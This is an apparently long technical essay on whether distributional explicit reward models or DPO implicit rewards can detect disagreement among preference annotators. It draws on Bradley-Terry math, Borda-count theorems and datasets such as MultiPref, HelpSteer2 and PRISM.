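# Distributional reward models and DPO rewards as diagnostics of preference disagreement

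## Explicit and implicit rewards, and the argument for keeping an explicit model

Large language models first learn from enormous quantities of text. They can then continue almost any passage, but they do not reliably answer questions in a way people find useful. Developers narrow this gap with further training, called post-training, and one widely used part of it uses people's choices between responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices in a preference dataset and use them to make the model more likely to write the kind of response that annotators chose.

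Almost everyone picks the same response on many prompts, but people disagree on others. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators per pair, includes a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects all physical discipline, and the other starts listing methods. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes and found annotators on opposite sides in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, a similar dataset with three to five annotators per pair, the figure was 24%.

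Developers can learn from such data by training a separate model to score responses, called an explicit reward model, and then training the language model to earn high scores. Some explicit reward models output a distribution of scores for each response, and their designers hope that a wide distribution marks a response on which people disagree. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. Each response then has an implicit reward, a single number calculated from the language model's probabilities. DPO is simpler and needs less compute, but in its standard form it doesn't provide the spread of scores. How much developers lose without that spread depends on what each kind of reward is calculated from.

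### From choices to an explicit reward model

Most of this work starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. (DPO depends on this.)

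The formula also uses one reward function for all annotators. If 73% of the votes go to one response, a reward margin of 1 fits them equally well whether each annotator is unsure or a firm majority disagrees with a firm minority.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers. They then have it write pairs of responses, ask annotators to choose between them, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

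The reward model often begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one linear layer on top, which turns the network's internal representation of prompt and response into a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, training minimises the average over the dataset of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A pair adds 0.05 to this sum if the chosen response is three points ahead, and 3.05 if it is three points behind.

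When several annotators have judged the same pair, the training data can include either the majority label, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard practice, or every vote as a separate example. The choice affects what the margin can mean. If the votes split three to one and all of them are used, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of log 3, about 1.1, where the predicted probability equals the vote share of 75%. If only the majority label is used, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows.

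In the reinforcement-learning phase, the language model (the "policy") writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of responses that scored well. Developers subtract a penalty from the score as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once for classic RLHF, against two for DPO.

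### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal as the reinforcement-learning phase. Given a reward $r$, find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

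$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by the total of these products, $Z(x)$, so that the results sum to one. When $\beta$ is 0.1, raising a response's reward by 0.1 multiplies its odds against another response by about 2.7.

The proof starts by dividing the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Rearranging then gives the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_r$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, the optimal policy is $\pi_r$.

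This is not much help as a training recipe, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead run the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. In the margin it cancels:

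$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

A developer can compute the right-hand side from two language models. The last step is to substitute this margin into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimal policy, and minimise the loss directly. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order. This process doesn't require training a reward model or sampling new responses.

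What remains at the end is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It is positive for a response that training has made more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative for one that training has made less probable. Take two responses to one prompt, with invented log probabilities and $\beta$ at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments:

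| | Log probability, reference model | Log probability, DPO-trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | −42 | −35 | +7 | 0.7 |
| Response B | −38 | −41 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 1.0, which the logistic function converts to a 73% chance that an annotator picks A. If $\beta \log Z(x)$ were 0.4 for this prompt, the full rewards would be 1.1 and 0.1, and the margin would be the same. The margin does depend on $\beta$, however. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5 for their summarisation experiments, which would give a margin of 5 and a probability above 99% for the same log probabilities. Anyone reading a DPO margin as a forecast of votes therefore needs to know the $\beta$ used in training.

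Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The theorem covers only functions that give one number per response, so it doesn't show that DPO's single number can replace a distribution of scores.

People already use the implicit reward to decide which response is better. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, had DPO-trained models write several responses to each prompt, ranked them by implicit reward with a correction for length, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. Their models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, rose by more than eight percentage points. Ranking responses is an easier use of a single number than measuring whether people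 agree about them.

Current recipes usually combine DPO with other training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model family, reports the best overall results from supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists the same three methods as typical. Some pipelines still use explicit reward models. In *Ministral 3* (2026), a reward model ranks freshly sampled responses and DPO trains on the ranking, while *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on programmatic checks with no trained reward model. Much of the data also lacks human votes. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's DPO pairs simply rank a large model's response above a small model's, and a GPT model judged another 125,000.

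### Two separate design choices

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary explicit reward model and an implicit one differ very little. Developers can train both from the same language model, on the same data, with the same Bradley-Terry loss, and both score a response with a single number. The explicit model computes that number by applying a linear layer to the network's internal representation, and the implicit model computes it from the probabilities of the words in the response.

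Whether a reward model gives one number or a distribution is a separate choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed explicit reward models that estimate a distribution of possible scores for each response, for instance as a mean and a variance, and Zhang and colleagues later built their own. Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of reward:

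| | One score per response | A distribution of scores per response |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** (a separately trained model) | Standard Bradley-Terry reward model | The models of Siththaranjan and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues |
| **Implicit** (read off a DPO-trained model) | Ordinary DPO | DPO altered, or repeated several times, so that it yields a spread |

A distributional explicit reward model differs from ordinary DPO both in being a separate model and in predicting a distribution. If it identifies contested pairs better than DPO does, either difference could be the cause, but only the first is a reason to keep an explicit reward model. If the advantage comes entirely from predicting a distribution, a developer might get the same benefit from a version of DPO that yields one.

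Existing experiments mostly vary one thing at a time. Zhang and colleagues compared distributional reward models with standard ones, all of them explicit, on telling contested pairs from agreed ones. They report that the distributional models improved AUROC by 0.16, which is evidence for predicting distributions. AUROC is the chance that a random contested pair scores higher than a random agreed one, and 0.5 is guessing. Razin and colleagues compared explicit with implicit rewards, all single-score, and found that the implicit ones often rank responses less accurately, especially after a change of wording. This is evidence for separate reward models, but only for predicting which response people prefer. A model that does this well could still be poor at detecting disagreement.

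The models being compared can also differ in their training labels. Zhang and colleagues trained their distributional models on every annotator's vote. If such a model is compared with a DPO model trained on majority labels, some of the gap may arise because the DPO model never received the dissenting votes. Zhang and colleagues addressed this for their standard reward models by training each kind once on all the votes and once on majority labels, and a fair test of DPO would have to do the same.

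### The argument

Xiao and colleagues already advise using DPO for well-defined tasks with clear preferences and classic RLHF for open-ended ones. Their reasons concern how well the trained language model performs. The argument at issue here is about information, and it runs:

1. Value-laden preference data contain disagreement worth knowing about.
2. Distributional reward models reveal it.
3. DPO rewards cannot reveal it equally well.
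4. Nothing simpler does the job.

Therefore developers should keep an explicit reward model.

This argument is a reconstruction. Siththaranjan et al. and Zhang et al. argue for the first two premises, but drawing advice about DPO from their findings also requires something like the other two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain why disagreement matters with an imagined chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, and the students who need it lose out. If, for illustration, mentioning the grant makes the chatbot one unit less useful to 80% of customers and ten units more useful to the other 20%, four in five will vote against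 it, even though it raises average usefulness by 1.2 units. A developer who could see this split might well overrule the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the customer's income hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but never reaches the reward model.

It is less clear how much of the disagreement in real preference data looks like this. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of contested pairs by cause. Differences over how long or detailed the response should be played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while refusals on safety grounds played a part in 16% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 ones. A preference for shorter answers is real and may be worth knowing about, but the 39% and 24% rates of contested pairs are a poor measure of how often people clash over values. Even on summaries of forum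 posts, two people comparing DPO's output with PPO's agreed only 65% of the time in Rafailov and colleagues' human study.

The evidence that distributional models reveal disagreement is partly indirect. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested theirs on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged whether the response avoided going along with harmful requests. Their models detected the conflict between the two aims without information about which aim lay behind each label. That is encouraging, but the method might do less well in the case that matters, where people follow the same instructions and still choose differently. Zhang and colleagues' gain of 0.16 comes closer to that case because their annotators answered the same question.

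A single reward score can carry some information about disagreement, since annotators who split evenly should produce a small margin between the two responses. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard reward models separate the responses in contested pairs much as they do in agreed ones. One of their models, trained to predict HelpSteer2's averaged helpfulness ratings, put the responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 points apart when they diverged, and 0.86 points apart when most called it a tie. The average for contested pairs is about halfway between the other two, so the margin carries some signal, but a developer who saw a gap of 1.2 on a single pair could not tell which group it came from. All the reward models in this experiment were explicit. DPO shares the Bradley-Terry loss with some of them, so it probably has a similar weakness, but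 someone would have to measure it to confirm this.

The claim that no simpler method would work probably gets the least attention. MultiPref has four votes on every pair, so counting them is an obvious alternative for finding where its annotators disagreed. A predictive model is useful for pairs with only one vote, or for new responses that no annotator has seen. Even there, the comparison has to include simpler predictors, such as a small classifier trained to guess whether annotators will disagree.

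Keeping an explicit reward model can also mean either training the language model against it instead of using DPO, or training the language model with DPO and fitting the reward model alongside only to look for disagreement. The second option requires fitting one extra model and doesn't change the rest of the pipeline, so a developer could accept it on much weaker evidence.

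## What a split vote can mean

The argument for keeping an explicit reward model rests on the assumption that value-laden preference data contain disagreement worth knowing about. The usual evidence is a split vote, in which, say, 60 annotators choose one response and 40 choose the other. But a split vote has at least five possible causes, and doesn't always come from a stable difference between people.

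Annotators may be nearly indifferent between the responses, so their choices are almost random. They may be careless, and skim a response or click the wrong button. The prompt may also be ambiguous. In an example Zhang and colleagues give from HelpSteer2, a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in prose and the other imitates its command line, so annotators who choose differently may just have read the request differently.

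People also have different tastes. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and some readers prefer the long one. Finally, people have different values. Another MultiPref prompt asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response is a refusal and the other offers ideas, so an annotator's choice may depend on what they think a model should help with.

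Uncertainty from limited training data is separate from all five. A reward model trained on very few prompts about maritime law may give an uncertain prediction of which response people prefer, even if everyone would choose the same one. More training data would reduce that uncertainty, whereas more votes on a pair that divides people 60 to 40 would only confirm the division. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their distributional models are meant to capture variation from hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data, so the predicted distributions need not narrow to a point even with unlimited votes.

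| Source of uncertainty | Would the same person choose the same way again? | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | Often not | Nothing, since either response will do |
| Careless labelling | Often not | Collect more votes or improve the task |
| Ambiguous prompt | Probably, if they read it the same way again | Have the model ask what the user meant |
| Differing tastes | Usually | Adapt the style to the user |
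| Differing values | Usually | Decide openly whose view to follow, or present several |
| Model ignorance | Does not arise from the votes | Collect more training data |

### Two pairs with the same margin

Suppose 100 people vote on each of two pairs of responses, and both votes come out 60 to 40. In pair A, everyone is almost indifferent and has a 60% chance of choosing the first response each time they vote. In pair B, 60 people strongly prefer the first response, 40 strongly prefer the second, and all of them would vote the same way again.

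As with the three-to-one vote in the previous section, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the vote share. For a 60-40 vote, this gives a reward margin of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. An explicit reward model can reach this margin by scoring the responses 1.41 and 1.00. A DPO-trained model with $\beta = 0.1$ reaches it by raising the log probability of the first response, relative to the reference model, by about 4.1 more than that of the second. The vote share is the only information about the voters in the loss, so each kind of reward learns the same margin for pairs A and B.

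Training the language model towards the first response leaves nobody much worse off in pair A, but in pair B it gives 40 people a response they strongly dislike. For pair B, a developer might prefer to have the model ask a question or offer both responses.

Predicting a distribution doesn't solve this by itself. If the only evidence is the 100 anonymous votes on each pair, that evidence is the same for both pairs, and a distributional reward model has no more information than a single-score one. It can assign the pairs different spreads only by using other information, such as the wording of the responses, votes on similar pairs, or ratings of how strongly people felt. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 include ratings of strength, but standard Bradley-Terry training ignores them.

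### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, the instruction they were following, and even the day of the week if it affects the choice. It also includes momentary errors, so a method that detects hidden context may have found careless labelling rather than disagreement.

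Their main theorem is that when votes depend on hidden context, ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, given unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of votes that response $a$ wins against response $c$. The Borda count of $a$ is the average of $p(a,c)$ over all possible responses $c$ to the prompt, with the comparison of $a$ with itself counted as a half. The name comes from an old voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower.

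The proof is short. Leaving aside a small penalty on large rewards, the loss is lowest when every response $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) \;=\; \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side adds up the vote shares that the rewards predict for $a$, and the right side adds up the shares $a$ actually gets. If we add a half to both sides for the comparison of $a$ with itself, the left side becomes $S(r(a))$, where $S(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$ is the same increasing function for every response, and the right side becomes the Borda count times the number of responses. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

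Ranking by Borda count can differ from ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with a small population and three responses, which might be a specialised answer, a general one and a brief one. The numbers are how useful each group finds each response:

| Share of people | Specialised | General | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
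| **Average utility** | **6** | **2.8** | **2** |
| **Borda count** | **0.57** | **0.60** | **0.33** |

The specialised answer wins 60% of the votes against each of the others, but the general answer wins 90% against the brief one, which gives it the highest Borda count. The general answer therefore gets the highest reward, even though the specialised one is more than twice as useful on average. Solving the equations above gives rewards of about 1.03 for the specialised answer, 1.17 for the general one and 0 for the brief one. Those rewards predict that only 46% of people would choose the specialised answer over the general one, but 60% do. When one set of rewards has to fit several comparisons, the margin between two answers may not match the vote share for that pair.

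It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the Borda winner is just the majority's choice. The theorem matters more when a network gives similar responses similar scores, because votes on one pair then affect the margins of others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the ranking matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The ranking can fail to match when one response divides people more than another does, which is the case a developer would want to find.

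A distributional model could also help in this example. No single set of scores fits the vote shares of 60%, 60% and 90%, but a very wide distribution for the specialised answer, with narrow ones for the others, comes close. A model could learn from these shares that reactions to the specialised answer vary a lot. But the same shares would appear if each person judged that answer inconsistently, so the width wouldn't show whether people differ from one another.

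Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, DPO's implicit reward also orders responses by Borda count. The count is calculated against whichever alternatives the dataset contains, so the choice of alternatives can decide which response wins. In one of their examples, two equally large groups favour different responses, and raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. Collecting more votes would not remove this effect, even with unlimited data.

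In another of their examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward. DPO ranks medium ones first, even though nobody strongly wants them. So a single high reward can belong to a response that most people like a little or to one that divides them.

Shirali and colleagues found something similar in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four possible answers as competing responses and estimated rewards for three political groups. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although it was only the second or third preference in each group. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". These averages depend on an assumed formula relating rewards to choices, so the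 result is more an illustration than a measurement.

Several recent works accept the general result. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) repeats that unlimited data do not remove the problem, and *The Sign Estimator* describes it as giving too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, stress that developers end up with this voting rule even if they meant to stay neutral on how to combine preferences. But average utility is not obviously the better rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

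### What annotators disagree about

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 give some idea of which causes are common in ordinary preference data. Pairs of annotators agree only modestly in both, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Annotators preferred opposite responses in about 39% of MultiPref's response pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's (see the previous section).

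Those percentages rest on only three to five votes per pair. If 90% of people would choose the same response, four random annotators will still split about a third of the time, and if people are evenly divided, all four will agree one time in eight. So one contested pair is weak evidence of a divided population, even if thousands of them show a systematic pattern.

To find out what lay behind the splits, Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset separately to check that they could apply the categories consistently. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

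| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
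| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This is good evidence against treating every dissenting vote as noise, but weaker evidence that the votes are stable. Readers can usually think of a sensible reason for preferring either response, but that doesn't show that the same annotator would make the same choice again. The row for errors is also mixed, since an annotator might miss a factual mistake or might notice it and not much mind.

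The rows about refusals are the closest to disagreements over values. Disagreements about refusals hardly appear in HelpSteer2 but are common in MultiPref, probably in part because some of its prompts come from a collection that Anthropic built to provoke harmful answers. So the amount of value disagreement in a dataset depends heavily on its prompts. It also depends on the annotators. MultiPref used 189 people from Prolific, and HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 workers in the United States, all fluent in English, so neither would pick up many differences between countries.

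The strength of the preferences is a better guide to how many contested pairs resemble pair B. Zhang and colleagues report strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, which is a bit over a quarter of the contested pairs in MultiPref and three-fifths of those in HelpSteer2. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because MultiPref annotators said directly that one response was significantly better, while HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 and a gap of two points counted as strong. A strong preference can also be about something minor, such as the use of bullet points.

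### Data on value-laden questions

Other datasets are designed to capture disagreement over values. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, from large and diverse pools of raters. With that many ratings, researchers can measure a split accurately, but not explain it. The paper acknowledges that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

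*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 participants from many countries, who held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 responses. Participants were encouraged to discuss value-laden and controversial topics, and were deliberately given no guidelines on what makes a response good. Each score is linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile of the participant, so a model can use some of the otherwise hidden context. But because participants held their own conversations, the data are better suited to studying how individuals differ than to counting votes on one fixed pair.

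*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), from a separate team at Meta, provides evidence that people do split over values. The team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday chatbot prompts and, for each, selected one balanced response and two from opposite ends of a value dimension. Most prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. Participants chose among these three responses and a Llama model's default response.

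Preferences varied widely within every country. The most common position was near the balanced response, but substantial numbers of people leaned towards each combination of values. The researchers picked the responses to bring out these differences, so the survey shows that people disagree over values when responses offer a choice between them, but it doesn't measure how often such choices come up in normal use.

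Traditional and security-minded responses rarely come up when models write the options. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 21 language models the same questions in English, and nearly all the answers fell on the secular, autonomy-minded side, matching 41% of the human preference scores. Even among four responses sampled from a model, a traditional one appeared only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. When a user writes about struggling with a loss, some people would want a response that affirms their faith, but annotators can't vote for one that no model writes.

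In the taxonomy, style may dominate the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 partly because their responses differ more in style than in values. Responses that differ little in values also limit what any training method can learn. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried four approaches on PRISM's responses, including DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, and found that none could reliably steer a model towards all the value positions. All four improved when the researchers asked a single model to write four responses representing diverse values. That prompt raised coverage of traditional values to 60% and security-minded values to 53%.

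The same team used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. At least ten people annotated each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation. Ten votes measure a split far better than four, and an explanation can reveal whether the annotator objected to a response's length or its morals.

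Value-laden data can contain the disagreement that the premise requires, but in a dataset like HelpSteer2, most of the pairs that a diagnostic flags as contested will reflect disagreement about length and format.

### What binary votes leave open

A reward model can separate these causes only if the votes contain the information needed to do so. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a simple case where they don't. One response is worth 0 to everybody. Another is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, but the vote would be 50-50 in both cases. No method that sees only the votes can tell which response is better on average.

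Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what anonymous votes leave undetermined. They score a vote for the first response as +1 and one for the second as −1, and describe each question with three quantities. The aggregate preference $\mu$ is the average vote, 0.2 for a 60-40 split. Persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance across people of each person's average vote. The non-binary share $\alpha$ is how often people have no strict preference but must choose anyway, which in the model they do by tossing a fair coin.

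Anonymous votes determine $\mu$ and nothing more. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

For a 60-40 vote, $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to $0.96 - \alpha$. Pair A, where everyone is unsure in the same way, has $\tau = 0$. Pair B has $\tau = 0.96$, the maximum. The vote could also come from 20% of people who prefer the first response and 80% who don't care and toss a coin, which gives $\alpha = 0.8$. The result concerns the votes themselves, so it applies to both explicit reward models and DPO.

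Asking the same person twice would distinguish pair A from pair B. Two different people disagree 48% of the time on both pairs. One person's two answers also conflict 48% of the time on pair A, but never on pair B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two conflict rates always equals $\tau/2$. The proof assumes that someone's second answer is independent of their first, given their stable preferences. A person who remembers their first answer would look more consistent than they are, and so would a careless annotator who always clicks the left-hand response, unless the order of the responses changes.

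Repeated votes also can't separate all the causes of disagreement. Someone who always reads a prompt in an unusual way, or who follows their own idea of the instructions, adds to $\tau$ just as someone with unusual values does. Saravanan and colleagues state that persistent disagreement need not reflect a difference in values. Identifying the cause takes other evidence, such as the annotator's vote on a clarified prompt or their reasons for the original vote.

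Letting people answer "no preference" reveals $\alpha$, and combining those answers with repeated votes determines all three quantities. MultiPref already allows ties, and DPO can use them too. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to include ties and builds a DPO-style method on it.

Rankings of three responses can reveal differences that pairwise votes miss. Imagine that half of a population ranks three responses X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. In another population, half rank them Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y. Every pairwise vote in both populations is 50-50, but the compromise that nobody ranks last is Y in the first and X in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of populations like this in one of their proofs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026)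 proves a general version: binary comparisons are not enough to recover the preferences of hidden groups, but rankings can be. This matters for DPO methods that try to learn several groups' preferences at once. Response times might also help explain a split vote, since people tend to take longer to choose when their preference is slight.

Collecting repeated votes is expensive. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated data, and their theoretical guarantee requires nearly 900 repeated votes and about 3,500 single ones to estimate $\tau$ for one pair to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. The guarantee is conservative. Their simulations used 512 single votes per question and at most 64 repeats, but even that is far more than any of these datasets collects on each pair. A cheaper option is to have some annotators judge the same pair twice, across many different pairs. That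 would give the average amount of persistent disagreement in a dataset, though not which pairs it comes from.

In all these cases, explicit and implicit rewards have the same limitation, because neither can recover a distinction that is missing from the votes. Shirali and colleagues find that the two can differ when the data do identify annotators. An approximate correction to DPO only requires pairing each vote with another by the same person. If every type of user has voted on every pair, a DPO-style loss can find the policy with the highest average reward, after the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, but only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no such loss can use those pairs, so they instead train a separate reward model for each type of user. This is a reason to keep explicit reward models, but it depends on knowing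 who voted, and each of these models can give a single score rather than a distribution.

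## Reward heads that predict a distribution

A distributional reward model can learn from anonymous votes and requires only a small change to an ordinary reward model's network. An ordinary explicit reward model ends in a linear layer, called the reward head, which has one output. A distributional model's head has several outputs, which developers interpret as describing a distribution of rewards meant to cover everyone who might judge the response. One network produces the whole distribution in one pass, whereas an ensemble needs several models or heads.

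### The Gaussian head

A Gaussian head outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues keep $s$ positive by passing the raw second output $t$ through $\log(1+e^t)$. Under the model, an annotator's score for a response is a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the annotator picks the response with the higher draw.

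The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean $\mu_1-\mu_2$ and variance $s_1^2+s_2^2$. The probability that it is positive is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. The loss for a vote in favour of $y_1$ is minus the logarithm of this probability. If the means are one point apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted vote share is 92%. If both are 2, it is 64%.

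The votes contain no direct information about any response's spread, so $s$ can only come from how vote shares change with the opponent. A response gets a wide distribution when its vote share hardly depends on the opponent. In the previous section's example, the specialised answer won 60% of the votes against both the general answer and the brief one, while the general answer won 90% against the brief one. A Gaussian head can nearly reproduce these shares with means of 3.18 for the specialised answer, 1.28 for the general one and 0 for the brief one, and standard deviations of 10 for the specialised answer and 0.71 for the other two. With these values, it predicts that the specialised answer wins 58% against the general answer and 62% against the brief one, and that the general answer wins 90% against the brief one.

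When a prompt has only two responses, the votes provide one number, the share of voters who preferred a given response. The head outputs four numbers, a mean and a spread for each response, so its estimates of the individual spreads have to come from similar prompts.

The formula comes from a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose general version also allows the two scores to be correlated. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where to place labels on maps, gives the variance of the difference in that version as $s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1 s_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The Gaussian head sets $\rho$ to zero, a common simplification that looks doubtful for value-laden questions.

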